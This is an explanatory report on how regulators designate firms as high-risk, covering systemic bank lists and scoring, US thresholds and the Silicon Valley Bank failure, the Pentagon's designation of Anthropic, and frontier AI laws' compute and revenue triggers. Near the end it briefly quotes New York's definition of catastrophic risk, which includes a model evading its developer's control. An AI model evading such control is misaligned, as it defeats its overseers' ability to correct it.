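# Does designating firms as high-risk change what they do and how markets treat them?

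## What does it mean to designate a firm as high-risk?

Designation is an official act or rule that places a named firm in a category carrying extra duties, limits or scrutiny. Governments designate banks whose collapse would cause others to fail, suppliers they distrust and, since 2026, at least one developer of artificial intelligence (AI). They usually do so to make the firm safer or to protect other people from it. But the firm may also rearrange its business to escape the category, and investors, lenders and customers may treat it differently once the designation is public.

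Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show how much designations can differ. In November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis, moved the French bank BNP Paribas up a step on its yearly list of global systemically important banks. The bank must raise its extra capital buffer from 1.5% to 2% by January 2028, as Gandel reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The listing does not restrict who may bank with BNP Paribas.

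The other case concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts who may use its products and for what work. In September a US appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), while a California court's ruling against the government in a related suit stayed in effect. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposes, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

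### Four different acts

A general rule can impose extra regulation without a decision about any particular firm. Each firm applies the rule's test to its own business and takes on the duties if it meets the test. Outsiders may be unable to tell which firms are covered, so coverage by a general rule counts as designation only if the firms are named on a list or register.

The EU's AI Act works largely by general rule and applies the term "high-risk" to AI systems and their uses, not to firms. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under EU product laws that require an outside check before sale. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex, unless it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exception never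 applies to a listed system that profiles people. The provider makes this assessment and, if it concludes that a listed system is not high-risk, must document the assessment before sale and register.

Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as the provider's own documents describe it. A company can therefore sell one high-risk system alongside a dozen others that aren't, and selling that system doesn't make the company itself high-risk.

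With an individual decision, an authority assesses a particular firm and places it in the category. European bank regulation combines this with the mechanical approach. *On Becoming an O-SII* (Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues, 2019) studies the EU's "other systemically important institutions", banks that matter to the financial system of a single country. National authorities choose some of them by a numerical score, based on factors such as size and links to other banks, and others by supervisory judgement. An outsider with the relevant accounts can come close to predicting which banks will be chosen by score. Supervisory judgement depends on knowledge and opinion inside the authority, so investors have more to learn from the announcement and the bank has more to dispute.

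A graded rating sorts firms by degree. The FSB's list has five steps, with extra capital requirements ranging from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count more). According to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), regulators try to keep the top step empty to deter further growth. JPMorgan Chase is on the 2.5% step and Wells Fargo is on the 1% step, but a study that records only whether each bank is designated misses that difference.

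An exclusion order mainly burdens the firm's customers, suppliers, lenders and anyone else who deals with it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that contractors on the procurements covered by the Anthropic order may have to certify what they use, report it and remove it. The court read the procurement law behind the order as treating a supplier as a risk if it could deny or limit a function that the government thinks it needs, even if the supplier has no hostile intent.

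The term "high-risk" means little unless it is clear who or what is at risk. The risk may be to the buyer, but bank regulators worry about the rest of the financial system, and the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

### How a designation can act on a firm

Even a single designation combines several measures. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) describes those that apply to listed banks: a capital buffer, additional debt that can absorb losses, plans for winding the bank up in a crisis, and stricter supervisory expectations for risk management. Violon, Durant and Toader (2020), in *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks*, also list weekly reports of the bank's main exposures, monthly reports of its largest sources of funding, and the yearly publication of the list, which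 should draw investors' attention to the banks on it. They warn that by "impact of designation" they mean the combined impact of all these measures.

The bundle can affect a firm through at least six channels, which don't all work in the same direction. In the table, safety means how unlikely the firm is to fail or cause harm.

| Channel | Share price | Borrowing cost | Sales | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
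| Cost of the duties | Down | Down if the duties make default less likely, otherwise up | Down if the firm raises prices or shrinks | Up if the duties work |
| New information | Up or down, depending on what investors expected | Up on bad news, down on good | Down on bad news, up on good | Little direct effect |
| Stigma | Down | Up | Down | Unclear |
| Implicit guarantee | Up | Down | Up | Down |
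| Seal of good supervision | Up | Down | Up | Up if supervisors catch what lenders miss, down if lenders just stop looking |
| Legal ban on dealing | Down | Up | Down | Up for the buyer, if the product was a danger; unclear for the firm's own conduct |

The cost of the duties is the most obvious of these. A bank that must fund itself with more shareholders' money and employ more compliance staff earns less on each share. Its lenders may still welcome the duties, because the extra capital absorbs losses before they do. In an industry where the duties are mostly paperwork, lenders get no such protection, and their borrower is slightly poorer.

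The FSB's scoring method and the high-level indicators that go into each bank's score are public, so a careful investor can work out much of the list of designated banks in advance. If investors already expect a bank to be designated, its share price should not move on the day of the announcement, however burdensome the duties are, because it will have moved earlier.

Stigma is a loss of trust or business caused by the label itself, beyond the cost of the duties and beyond what was already known about the firm. If the announcement also reveals new facts, the loss they explain belongs to the information channel. Andrieș and colleagues use "stigma effect" differently, to mean the market's penalty on a bank for having to meet added requirements, which this report counts as part of the cost of the duties. They distinguish it from an older use in central banking, where banks avoid emergency loans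 because they might look weak if anyone found out. That older sense is closer to the one used here, though part of the banks' fear is that outsiders would learn something true.

Stigma is hard to measure because it is estimated by subtracting every other effect from the change in a firm's share price. Suppose a firm's shares fall 5% when a regulator names it. If the new duties account for 3% and bad news in the announcement accounts for 1%, stigma accounts for the remaining 1%. But if investors also came to believe that the state would now rescue the firm, and this belief raised the shares by 2%, then stigma must have lowered them by 3%, three times the first estimate. A move to a higher step, like BNP Paribas's, helps separate the effect of the duties from that of the label, because the duties grow while the label stays the same. The separation is imperfect because a higher step is also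 a kind of label, but it is better than a first listing allows.

An implicit guarantee is investors' belief that the state would rescue a firm it has called too important to fail, even if no law requires it to. Mint's *RBI retains SBI, HDFC Bank, ICICI Bank as Systemically Important Banks* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of India describes the banks on its list as too big to fail. Being on the list does not increase deposit insurance, though, so a customer with 800,000 rupees in State Bank of India is covered for only 500,000. If lenders still expect a rescue, they charge the bank less interest and monitor it less closely, which lets it take bigger risks. Economists call this moral hazard. Listing may add to the problem by strengthening the belief in a rescue, but the FSB's rules for listed banks are meant to counter it. These banks must hold bonds and similar instruments that authorities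 can write down or turn into shares when the bank is near collapse, so that investors take the loss instead of the state.

Designation can also make borrowing cheaper if lenders take it as a sign of good supervision and think the firm is less likely to get into trouble. Andrieș and colleagues describe a "safe effect" of this kind for bondholders, who learn more about a listed bank and see it build up capital. A guarantee lowers borrowing costs for a different reason, which is that lenders expect somebody else to pay if the firm gets into trouble. Researchers cannot tell the two effects apart from a fall in borrowing costs without separate evidence on how much risk the firm is taking.

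A legal ban cuts sales directly, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of stigma. A contractor that removes a product from its government work is obeying the ban, but one that also removes it from its private business is doing more than the ban requires, and at least some of that is due to stigma. The two effects are even harder to separate when officials announce broader restrictions than the statute provides. A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) distinguishes the formal designations of Anthropic from an earlier social media post by the defence secretary that barred contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. A firm that cut ties that week might have been responding to the post, the law or its own caution.

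A ban also gives a firm a reason to do whatever would get it lifted, which may not be safer in general. The Anthropic dispute began when the Pentagon wanted the company to remove some restrictions on how its models may be used. Each side could call its preferred outcome the safe one, since the court's majority thought the restrictions could make the product unreliable for military operations, while Anthropic said they guarded against autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

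### Why a plain comparison misleads

Someone who wants to know whether being on the FSB's list makes banks stronger might compare listed banks with unlisted ones. Violon and colleagues report each group's average top-quality capital as a share of total assets, using a sample of 97 large banks from 22 countries. They count a bank as listed if it was on the FSB's list at least once between 2011 and 2016.

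| | 2005–11 | 2012–16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed banks | 4.33% | 5.31% | +0.98 points |
| Never listed | 4.94% | 5.68% | +0.74 points |
| Gap | −0.61 points | −0.37 points | +0.24 points |

Authorities choose firms for being large, complex or dangerous, so designated firms differ from the rest before they are designated. Because of this selection problem, comparing listed and unlisted banks only in the later period would wrongly suggest that the list weakened the listed ones. They had less capital than the others in that period, but the gap was wider before the list took effect. Looking only at the change in listed banks overstates the list's effect, because their capital rose by 0.98 points while that of unlisted banks rose by 0.74 points without any listing. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 0.24 points.

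Even the 0.24 points may partly reflect new capital rules rather than the list. Those rules applied to all banks and came in over the same years, and Violon and colleagues note that they may have affected listed banks differently because of the business they do.

Subtracting the change at unlisted firms can also make the estimate worse. Imagine 100 factories that each average 5 injuries a year over the long run, with only luck making some years better than others. A regulator lists the ten worst, which had 9 injuries each. The next year every factory has 5. The listing had no effect, yet injuries at the listed factories fell by 4. Injuries at the other ninety rose from an average of about 4.6 to 5, so comparing the two groups makes it look as if the listing prevented about 4.4 injuries per factory. Any regime that names firms after an unusually bad year will produce this pattern.

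### What a credible comparison needs

One remedy is to study announcements that nobody expected. Researchers can then measure the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain. For example, if a share that normally moves in step with the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Because researchers measure this return over a short period, differences between firms that develop slowly have little effect on it.

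Official designations seldom come as a complete surprise to investors. The *Financial Times* printed a supposed list of important banks in November 2009, two years before the official one, and 19 of its 24 names turned out to be right. The EU's list of nationally important banks came out in April 2016, but Denmark had identified its own in June 2014. Share-price studies also miss firms without publicly traded shares, which is mainly why Andrieș and colleagues could use only 54 of the 173 institutions on the EU list. Even for listed firms, share prices reflect what investors expect and don't directly measure whether the firm became safer.

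When designation is not a surprise, a sharp cut-off can help isolate its effect. If a regulator designates every bank with a score of 100 or more, a bank at 101 is nearly the same as a bank at 99, but only the first takes on the duties. A later difference across many such pairs is therefore probably due to designation. This comparison fails if banks can keep their scores just below 100, or if supervisors use their judgement to designate banks below the cut-off. It also can't be used to measure the effect on firms far above the cut-off. Timing can be a problem too, as Violon and colleagues could not fix a clear date when the FSB's constraints began, because regulators phased them in and banks could adjust early or late.

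To measure the effect of being listed, researchers can compare listed firms with similar unlisted ones, if there is some reason to think both groups would have followed parallel trends without the designation. The largest firms may have no close match. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at its level of the FSB's list, and no unlisted bank resembles it much. The effect of an exclusion order against a single company is even harder to measure, because its closest rivals are the firms most likely to pick up the business it loses. If the excluded company loses $10 million in sales and a rival wins all of it, the difference between their sales shifts by $20 million, twice the actual loss.

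## How do regimes choose between size and risk as the trigger?

A sharp cut-off helps researchers measure what a designation does, but legislators draw cut-offs to decide which firms a duty covers. The test they set for this is called a trigger. A size-based trigger uses a measure of scale, such as assets, revenue or staff. A risk-based trigger uses a measurement or judgement of the harm that a firm or its product could cause. Legislators nearly always care about the harm, so when they choose size, they are using it as a proxy for harm, which is hard to measure.

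### The case for exempting small firms

Some costs of regulating a firm barely depend on how much it produces. Someone at the firm has to read the rules, keep the records and file the reports, and someone at the regulator has to check them. The benefit is the harm avoided, which usually grows with the firm's output. So it makes sense to cover a firm only if:

expected harm avoided > fixed cost of compliance + fixed cost of supervision

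Suppose a rule halves the harm a firm causes. Whatever the firm's size, complying costs it $800,000 a year and supervising it costs another $200,000.

| Firm | Units a year | Expected harm per unit | Harm avoided | Cost | Worth covering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, average risk | 1,000,000 | $5 | $2.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Small, average risk | 50,000 | $5 | $125,000 | $1 million | No |
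| Large and safe | 1,000,000 | $1 | $500,000 | $1 million | No |
| Small and dangerous | 50,000 | $100 | $2.5 million | $1 million | Yes |

If every firm in the industry has average risk, size is an excellent proxy. Covering a firm is worth the expense once it makes more than 400,000 units, and the regulator can set the threshold there without reassessing any firm's risk. But if the industry consists of the large safe firm and the small dangerous one, the same threshold covers the wrong firm. The regulator spends $1 million to avoid $500,000 of harm, when spending that money on the small firm would have avoided $2.5 million. Size fails here because risk per unit varies more than size does. The large firm makes 20 times as many units, but each of the small firm's units is 100 times as dangerous.

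In *Does Size Matter?*, the law professor C. Steven Bradford models this trade-off mathematically. He argues that larger firms can spread the fixed costs of regulation, and some of the variable ones, over more business, while the benefits generally vary in proportion to a firm's size. Exempting small firms is then efficient, even if costs and benefits don't rise in a straight line. The same reasoning supports tiering, in which small firms have lighter duties instead of none. It is hard to imagine a regulation with no fixed costs, since firms must at least read and understand it, but without them the answer would depend on the exact shape of the cost and benefit curves.

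Officials who exempt small firms must define the size threshold and check which firms fall below it. This added work weakens the case for exempting firms that are only slightly too small to be worth regulating.

*Should Size Matter* (2012) raises a more serious objection in discussing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened the rules on company accounts and led to complaints about costs at small firms. If small firms break the law more often, making them report does more good, so high compliance costs alone can't justify a blanket exemption. It is difficult to find out whether they do, because nobody can be certain how firms behave when regulators don't scrutinise them, and an exemption can therefore look successful partly because nobody is collecting the evidence against it.

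Evidence on workplace deaths shows that it also matters whether the regulator measures the size of the site or of the company. US safety regulators put a small business's only site in the same tier as a site of equal size owned by a bigger company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief*, researchers at RAND, a research institute, found fewer deaths at the small businesses' sites than at same-size sites of medium-sized companies. A trigger based on company size could separate these two groups, unlike one based on site size, though the finding doesn't explain why the medium-sized companies did worse.

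The example so far assumes that firms produce the same amount whatever the rule. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, drops that assumption in *Optimal regulation with exemptions* (2019). He points out that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt, and because the exemption draws harmful activity to them. If a large manufacturer must pay for safe waste disposal and a small contractor needn't, the contractor can charge less and win more of the work, so more waste is disposed of unsafely.

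Firms may also shrink to become exempt, which can reduce or increase the harm they cause others. Suppose a regulated firm causes $1 of harm per unit and an exempt one causes $2. If a firm cuts its output from 100,000 units to 40,000 to escape regulation, total harm falls from $100,000 to $80,000. If it needs to cut only to 60,000 units, harm rises to $120,000. The firm has no reason to consider either change because other people bear the harm. This is one way to understand Kaplow's result that firms' incentive to shrink below a size threshold can be too weak as well as too strong.

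In an earlier draft, Kaplow (2013) found that a regulator with every tool in the model, including taxes on output, could get the best possible result from voluntary regulation. In the example, the regulator would tax unregulated units at $2 and regulated ones at $1. If compliance cost $50,000, a firm making more than 50,000 units would choose to be regulated, so the regulator wouldn't need to set a size threshold. But setting the taxes requires knowing the harm per unit, which regulators of rare disasters don't know.

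### Comparing the triggers

Risk-based triggers come in two forms. A regulator can put several indicators into a formula, or it can judge each firm on the evidence.

| | Size line | Risk formula | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good if harm per unit of size is similar across firms | Better if the indicators and weights track harm | Potentially best, but depends on the officials |
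| Ease of measurement | Ordinary accounts often suffice | Many firms must report the same data | Slow, and often needs confidential information |
| Room for gaming | Firms can stay small or split up | Firms can cut whichever indicator is cheapest to cut | No number to aim at, but firms can lobby |
| Legal certainty | High | Fairly high if the formula is public | Low |
| Speed of ageing | Fast if the line is a fixed sum of money | Slower if scores are relative, though indicators date | Little in principle, but practice changes with the officials |

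A size threshold lets firms avoid duties by staying just below it. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* reports that France, which starts some duties at 50 employees, has many firms with exactly 49. But a threshold also helps firms plan, because a firm with 30 employees knows that the duties don't apply to it. Under a case-by-case system, a firm might learn that it is high-risk only after building the business that led to the designation.

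Fixed monetary thresholds also become stricter over time, even if no one changes them. If a typical bank's assets grow by 5% a year, they double in about 14 years, and a threshold that once covered only the largest banks starts to cover mid-sized ones. Technical proxies, such as the training-compute thresholds in frontier AI laws, can also become outdated.

### How regulators score global banks

The best-documented risk formula is used to produce the Financial Stability Board's list of global banks. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, designed it to estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do. Size still helps decide which banks take part. Regulators score a main sample of large banks. An additional sample includes other banks with exposures (roughly, loans, investments and commitments) above €200 billion, but regulators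 don't score them.

The figures below for totals, cut-offs and steps come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Collect the indicators.** Each bank reports the same set of figures to its national supervisor.
2. **Turn each figure into a share.** Regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for the whole sample, which stands in for the world total. Exposures in the sample came to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, so a bank with €2,246 billion had 2% of them. That is 200 basis points, since a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.
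3. **Combine the shares within each category.** Suppose the bank has €796 billion of the sample's €26,525 billion in cross-border claims, and €653 billion of its €21,778 billion in cross-border liabilities. Each is about 3%, so it scores 300 for cross-border activity.
4. **Average the five categories.** Each counts equally, and regulators round the result to the nearest basis point.
5. **Compare the average with the cut-off.** A bank with 130 basis points or more goes on the list, and its score determines its capital buffer.

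A complete set of scores for this imaginary bank might be:

| Category | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities across borders | 300 |
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued | 150 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting and trading, where customers might struggle to find a replacement | 100 |
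| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading or sale | 100 |

The scores add up to 850 and average 170, which puts the bank on the lowest step, with an additional capital buffer of 1% of risk-weighted assets. If those assets are €800 billion, the buffer is €8 billion. The bank would need 300 more points across the five categories to reach the next step, and would have to lose a little over 200 to leave the list.

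The list published in November 2026 has 29 banks, the same ones as the year before. Portfolio gives the complete distribution:

| Score | Buffer | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | Five, including HSBC and Citigroup |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays and UBS |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank and Santander |

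Unlike a size threshold, the formula can put a smaller bank on the list and leave a larger one off. A bank that scores 300 for size and 60 in every other category averages 108 and stays off the list. A bank with a fifth of the first bank's exposures could score 60 for size and 160 in every other category, which averages 140 and puts it on the list.

Santander, for example, gets almost half of its overall score from cross-border activity. Using data for the end of 2025, OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026) reports 493 basis points for cross-border activity, 178 for size and 166 for complexity, with an overall score of 208. The overall score was 203 a year earlier, and a rise in complexity from 150 to 166 accounts for about three of the five added points.

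For 2027, however, Spain also requires Santander to hold a 1.25% capital buffer because of its importance at home. Only the higher buffer applies, so the 1% buffer for its global listing adds nothing that year. This almost separates the effect of the label from the effect of a higher capital requirement, though the global listing still brings other duties.

The weights are the easiest part of the formula to dispute. Giving each category a fifth is simple, but nobody has shown that cross-border activity and complexity contribute equally to the damage a failing bank does. The formula also makes some assets count for far more than others. At the end of 2024, the whole sample held only €756 billion of "Level 3" assets, which banks value largely with their own models because market prices are missing. A bank with €7.6 billion of them had 1% of the total. Level 3 assets are one of three equally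 weighted indicators in one of five categories, so that 1% added about 6.7 basis points to the bank's overall score. The bank would have needed about €374 billion of exposures to gain the same amount through size.

In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability category at 500, after finding that it affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. A category at the cap adds 100 to the overall average, so a bank can't reach 130 through these services alone. Supervisors keep some discretion, because they can use their judgement to put a bank on a different step from the one its score implies.

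Thresholds based on relative scores need less updating as banks grow than thresholds set as a fixed sum of money. Exposures in the sample grew by 69% between 2013 and 2024, but a bank that grew at the same pace kept the same size score. The drawback is that a bank's score can rise because its rivals shrank. The Federal Reserve, which sets the buffers for American banks, also uses a method with fixed coefficients, under which scores rise as banks grow with the economy. It has proposed adjusting those coefficients each year for inflation and economic growth.

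The formula is slow to raise a bank's buffer, though. The 2026 list uses data from the end of 2025, two years before BNP Paribas must meet its higher buffer. Reductions are faster, since under the general rule a lower requirement applies immediately unless the national authority delays it. The Japanese bank MUFG dropped a step in 2026, from 1.5% to 1%.

### The American $50 billion line

The United States tried a much simpler trigger for its domestic banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The threshold made it clear which banks the law covered. But it put regional lenders with fairly ordinary businesses in the same legal category as JPMorgan Chase, even though the Federal Reserve could set tougher standards for the largest banks.

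The Office of Financial Research, which the same law created inside the Treasury to study financial risk, argued in 2017 that size alone isn't enough to identify systemically important banks. Banks with similar assets can differ greatly in their links to other firms, the complexity of their business and how easily customers could replace them. The office favoured a test with several factors, like the one for global banks. Its argument applies to any asset threshold, so it offered little support for simply raising the existing one.

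In 2018 Congress raised the size threshold to $250 billion. It also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if their risks justified it. In effect, Congress replaced one size threshold with two and put a risk-based trigger between them. The Federal Reserve then sorted the larger banks into categories by size and a few other measures of risk, and gave most of those in the middle range lighter requirements.

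Silicon Valley Bank was in that range when it failed in March 2023, with a little over $200 billion in assets. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers, many of them technology companies, had good reason to withdraw their money quickly once they doubted the bank, and they did so within days. The government then protected all the bank's depositors, including the uninsured ones, because it feared the panic would spread.

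People still disagree about how much the higher threshold contributed. In its own review, published the following month, the Federal Reserve concluded that the looser requirements and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made it harder to supervise the bank effectively. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to meet the full requirement to hold assets it could quickly sell for cash, and the Federal Reserve estimated that it would have fallen short. The shortfall would have given supervisors a formal breach to act on before the run.

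Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and had the power to act on them, and that the law still allowed the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on a bank of this size. Harder stress tests might not have helped, because the tests in those years mostly used recession scenarios with falling interest rates, and this bank was vulnerable to rising rates.

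Defenders of the 2018 change are probably right that the old $50 billion threshold would not have been enough to save Silicon Valley Bank, but that is a demanding test for a trigger. The bank had passed $50 billion years before it failed, so the old threshold would have brought stricter standards while it was still growing and had more time to correct its mistakes. Raising the threshold made it easier for the bank and its supervisors to put off those corrections.

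The formula for global banks would have missed the bank too. With a little over $200 billion in assets, it would have scored only about 20 basis points for size, and it was not a major participant in cross-border banking or derivatives. The formula estimates the damage a bank's failure would do and largely leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. A trigger aimed at this danger would have used uninsured deposits and losses on bonds, but regulators would have had to choose those indicators before the failure made them obvious.

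### How the US designates firms that are not banks

For insurers, asset managers and other non-banks, US law relies on judgement. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, designate a company if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The council can also designate a healthy company if the nature, scale or mix of its activities could pose such a threat. Under the council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), the Federal Reserve sets the standards that a designated company must meet.

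The Council begins with a preliminary review, based largely on public information and what regulators already hold. If it remains concerned, it makes a deeper assessment and asks the company for data. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must then support a proposed designation. The company can ask for a hearing before the final vote, which requires the same majority. It can also challenge a final designation in court. The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

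The Council at first used size as a formal screen. Under its 2012 guidance, it reviewed companies more closely if they had at least $50 billion in assets and also passed one of several other thresholds, such as a certain amount of debt, but passing the screen did not lead to automatic designation. The Council later designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to strike down its designation in 2016, partly because the Council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. A court can require a council to justify its judgement, but is unlikely to consider whether a particular bank can bear the cost of exceeding a size threshold set by Congress.

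All four companies eventually lost the label. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has designated no firm in over a decade. During that time it has repeatedly changed its approach, while the legal test has stayed the same. In 2019 it decided to look at risky activities across the market before considering individual companies. In 2023 it dropped that order, which made designation easier to use, but it then designated no firms.

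In March 2026 the Council proposed returning to an approach that starts with activities and practices. Its members voted unanimously for the proposal, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Council would reserve designation for risks that this approach did not adequately address, according to Orrick's *FSOC issues updated guidance on nonbank financial company designations* (2026). In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise expects the additional requirements to make the path to designation longer and narrower.

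The proposal was apparently still unfinished in the autumn. In July the Council's members heard a summary of the public comments and planned to keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes on the budget and the previous minutes at their 29 September meeting but mentions no vote on the guidance. The 2023 guidance therefore seems to have remained in force.

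Regulating a dangerous activity has one clear advantage over designating firms. If the same rule covers everyone, the business can't escape it by moving to a smaller or unlisted competitor, which is the problem Kaplow identified with exemptions. But the Council can't write most of those rules. It can only recommend them to other regulators, who may disagree or lack the power to act. An activity rule also works poorly if the danger comes from one firm's unusual combination of businesses that would each be harmless alone.

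GRIP's *FSOC seeks comment on proposed interpretative guidance for nonbank designation* also describes a pre-designation "off-ramp" in the proposal. In the 2019 version, the Council would tell a company under review which risks it was concerned about, so that the company could reduce them and avoid designation. If this works, the threat of designation makes a firm safer even though the firm is never designated. A study that compared designated firms with all others would put this firm in the undesignated group and count its improvement as evidence against designation.

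## How do frontier AI laws decide which developers are covered?

Legislators who regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, also have to choose whether to cover developers by size or by risk. They have defined the harm they worry about quite precisely. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the companion to the bill that became the final version of New York's RAISE Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

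But the Act doesn't use this definition to decide which developers it covers. Nobody has a record of such incidents from which to estimate how likely a model is to cause one, so legislators rely on proxies. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to reach it, while 20,000 such chips would need just under four months. So a developer needs very many chips to cross the threshold, and will normally know in advance that it is going to cross it.

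### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

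Article 52 lets the developer try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. A developer that used a great deal of compute to train a model with disappointing capabilities would have an obvious case.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, capability test results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed. The EU therefore combines a numerical threshold with judgement, as it does for nationally important banks.

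Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one yet. The list would name models, though outsiders would usually know who had made each one. As with the Act's high-risk systems, the category applies to each model and not to the company.

### Compute and revenue in California and New York

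California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The compute threshold applies to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, so coverage can start before training is finished.

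A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. It exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

Both laws give every frontier developer some basic duties. In New York, each must publish a short report when it deploys a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days to report an incident. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers' additional duties include publishing a safety framework, registering with the state and regularly submitting summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

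The revenue test counts revenue from any business, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model could be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. A research laboratory owned by a big technology group counts as large because of the group's revenue, while an independent laboratory with an identical model and no customers does not. Revenue indicates how easily a company can pay for compliance, but it is only loosely related to what the company's models can do.

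It also registers growth late. A developer whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 doesn't count as large until January 2029. That delay would hardly matter in banking, but several generations of AI models may come out in the meantime.

New York requires a large company to have a safety framework for its frontier models, but not for smaller models it trains with less than 10^26 operations.

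### How New York replaced its spending test

New York's legislature originally chose a different test, based on training compute and its cost rather than revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

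The bill based the compute cost of a model's final training run on average published cloud prices in the United States, regardless of what the developer paid. A company therefore couldn't get below the threshold by using its own chips or getting a discount from a supplier. Salaries and abandoned experiments didn't count toward the threshold.

A spending threshold allows more compute as computing gets cheaper. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations. If the price halves, the same money buys 2 × 10^26, and a developer can use twice as much compute to train a model before the law covers it. With a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations, more companies can afford to reach it as prices fall. California legislators had already faced this problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. Critics complained that cheaper compute would bring in far more than frontier models, and the bill's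 sponsors added a $100 million cost requirement.

The original New York bill also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. Without this rule, a company could have avoided the duties on the model it sold by keeping a large model in-house and selling a smaller one distilled from it.

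Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and dropped the distillation rule. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the original bill allowed, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

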